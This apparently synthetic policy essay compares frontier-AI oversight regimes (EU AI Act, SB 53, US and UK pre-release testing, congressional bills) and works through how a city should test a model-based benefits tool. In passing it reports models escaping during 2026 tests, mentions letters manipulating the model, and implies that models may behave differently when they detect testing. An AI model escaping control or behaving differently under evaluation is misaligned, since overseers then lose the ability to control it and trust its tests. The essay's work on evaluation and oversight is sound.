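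Holding a model back costs a company sales, so these decisions are some evidence that it takes its own rules seriously. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October partly by saying that it had held Mythos back for four months. But the same company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and profits from a release. Johnson also reports Amodei's suggestion that Anthropic will not hold back alone while competitors overtake it. A customer therefore cannot assume that the company would make the same decision if a rival were about to release a similar model.

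Anthropic has let the outside evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside the company with "employee-like access". This should make it harder to overlook a bad result, but the company still makes the final decision.

### The EU's duties and the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm.

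The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing. It must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer does not need anyone's approval before releasing the model.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can be as high as those for providers of high-risk systems. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

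The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, agree to write a framework setting out their risk thresholds and to send the AI Office a report on each new model explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. They also normally have to involve independent outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to its models.

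The Code also requires a developer to say who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, the manager who wants to release a model might own its risk, while internal auditors report to the board on whether the risk process works. If the same manager did both, the board would depend on the person with the most to gain from a release.

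### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. When these larger developers release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. All covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The larger developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about these risks.

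The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach as an answer to an evidence dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may fix bad rules in place, but if they wait, people may suffer serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a role in checking it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report acknowledges that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models. (One of its authors has since joined the agency that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

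According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks of this kind. But SB 53 requires no independent audit and does not let the state block a release, so a company could disclose a worrying result and still release the model.

### Government testing in the United States and United Kingdom

Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the US government assesses models' cyber capabilities with classified tests. If a model exceeds a classified threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the developer first releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Developers take part voluntarily.

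The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes adding federally funded research centres as assessors, because they do not depend on developers' money. It also calls for public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Keeping the tests themselves secret means that a city cannot use the results, but it is easier to justify, because a published list of hacking tasks could help both attackers and developers who want to train for the test.

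CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing and standards, and the UK's AI Security Institute also test models before release under agreements with developers. Both rely on developers' cooperation, so a developer can decide which model to share, when to share it and how much access to give.

The US government can still intervene after a release. On 12 June 2026, three days after the public release of Fable 5, Anthropic announced that the government had ordered restrictions on access to it, according to the Center for AI Safety.

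Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have also voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract in December and still release a model in January that no auditor had examined.

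### The proposals in Congress

As of December 2026, the US Congress had three major proposals for frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations and set no binding federal safety standards.
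- The MONITOR Act would also use independent verifiers, but a developer would need approval before it could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

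Hashim and his co-authors call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. The act is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though only one sponsor is a Republican.

None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with an earlier federal draft, which would have suspended state rules on model development for three years. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues for a single national statute because differing rules are costly and confusing. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations answered this kind of argument in a letter asking the Senate not to replace strong state laws with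 weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026). If Congress passed strict testing rules, developers would have a good case for one set of tests. Until then, overriding the states would remove the few binding rules that exist.

### The UK government's position

Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing in a BBC interview on 6 December. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports the argument that British law could achieve little because companies develop most frontier models in the United States and China. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports that Reynolds also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. The stated risk of acting alone is that Britain might lose access to the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something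 any one country could pass’*).

This risk is real, because a developer can postpone a release in one country more easily than it can change a model. But a British law could accept tests done under American or EU rules, which would leave developers with little extra work. The government has not permanently ruled out legislation. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told a parliamentary committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

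### Licensing, disclosure or rules for systems?

Supporters of licensing argue that a developer should have to persuade someone else that a model is safe before releasing it, because some mistakes cannot be undone. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot get the copies back. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic also says it wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but it warns against overly broad powers.

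The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed check before release would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. If five developers each released a model every six weeks, and each review occupied a team for 30 days, the agency would need four teams working all year. With only two, it would have to delay safe models or approve some that it had hardly examined. The institute adds that, with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

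The case for mandatory disclosure with outside checks is that nobody yet knows enough to set a good pass mark. Disclosure produces the evidence needed to set one while letting development continue, and independent checks make false claims riskier for developers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can.

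But disclosure alone does not prevent harm, because the company still decides whether the disclosed risk is acceptable. ARI and its co-signatories therefore want mandatory, independent audits and enforceable government standards. Competition between verifiers could also make matters worse if developers choose and pay them, as experience with other audits suggests.

Others would regulate only the systems built on a model. A benefits tool has an intended purpose, so a regulator can ask how many applicants it wrongly flags. The model behind it may be harmless in a recipe app, and a developer that had to prove the model safe for every conceivable use could never release it. Rules for systems also leave the decision to bodies that know the subject, such as a welfare authority.

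A model can do harm before anyone has built a product on it. The models that escaped during tests in the summer of 2026 were still with their developers. A criminal can also ask a chatbot for help with hacking without using a regulated system. Even a careful company cannot repair a hidden fault in a model that it only rents.

The best approach therefore depends on the harm. Wrong flags come from how a particular tool handles particular applicants, so rules for systems suit them best. When a model could help someone carry out a large-scale attack, a check on finished systems comes too late, and there is a strong case for letting a government block the model. That power should at first cover only a few well-defined capabilities, because tests for vaguer dangers would not yet give an agency good grounds to refuse. Disclosure helps with both kinds of harm, provided developers also tell their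 business customers what they need to know.

### What can the city take from the model provider's tests?

Suppose the city builds a new version of the benefits tool itself, using a general-purpose model that reads each application with its letters and payslips and recommends whether to flag it. The city is then both provider and deployer, and must do the conformity assessment. The model developer's signature on the Code of Practice does not replace that assessment.

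| Question | What the developer's tests can contribute | What the city must test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model read documents correctly? | Accuracy on standard documents, and known weak languages | Errors on a random sample of its own applications |
| Can a letter manipulate it? | Success rates of known attacks | Attacks on the whole tool, with its real permissions |
| Does it treat groups equally? | Differences found in general tasks | Wrong flags by group among the city's applicants |
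| Do the safeguards get in the way? | A list of what they are meant to block | The share of real letters that they block |
| Will it stay the same? | The version number and notice of changes | The full set of tests after each change |

The city can't answer any of these questions from the developer's tests of whether the model will help with weapons or hacking. The developer's accuracy figures are more useful, but the city has to convert them into an error rate per application. If a model reads 98% of payslips correctly and each application contains five, the chance of at least one mistake per application is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, which means about 960 of every 10,000 applications would contain a misread payslip. This assumes that the mistakes are independent. If they cluster in badly scanned files, fewer applicants are affected, but each may have several errors. To find out how many of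 these mistakes lead to a wrong flag, the city has to test the finished tool.

A filter meant to stop harmful requests may also block letters from applicants who explain a missed deadline by describing violence at home, drug addiction or a suicide attempt. If each applicant sent one letter and the filter blocked 1% of them, it would block 100 letters a year, and many might come from people in crisis. The city should send every blocked letter to a member of staff and make sure that a block never counts against the applicant.

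To test for unequal treatment, the city can use pairs of letters that differ in only one respect. For example, it might rewrite 500 old letters with the mistakes of someone still learning the language, keeping the facts the same. Suppose the tool then flags 30 applications that it had not flagged before and stops flagging 10 others. If the writing style made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in 1,000 tests. This would be good evidence of a fault that no general score from the developer would have shown. The city should still count wrong flags among real applicants, because people differ in more than their writing.

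The city can test with real past applications, passed through the tool in the normal way. These give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than an artificial puzzle would. The city should remove any instruction that mentions testing and compare the results with those from live use.

The purchase contract should fix the model version, require notice before the developer changes or withdraws it, and give the city details of the tests relevant to reading documents. The city also needs a way to work without the model. The order restricting access to Fable 5 came three days after its public release. A city that had just moved its benefits office to such a model would have had applications waiting and no tested replacement.
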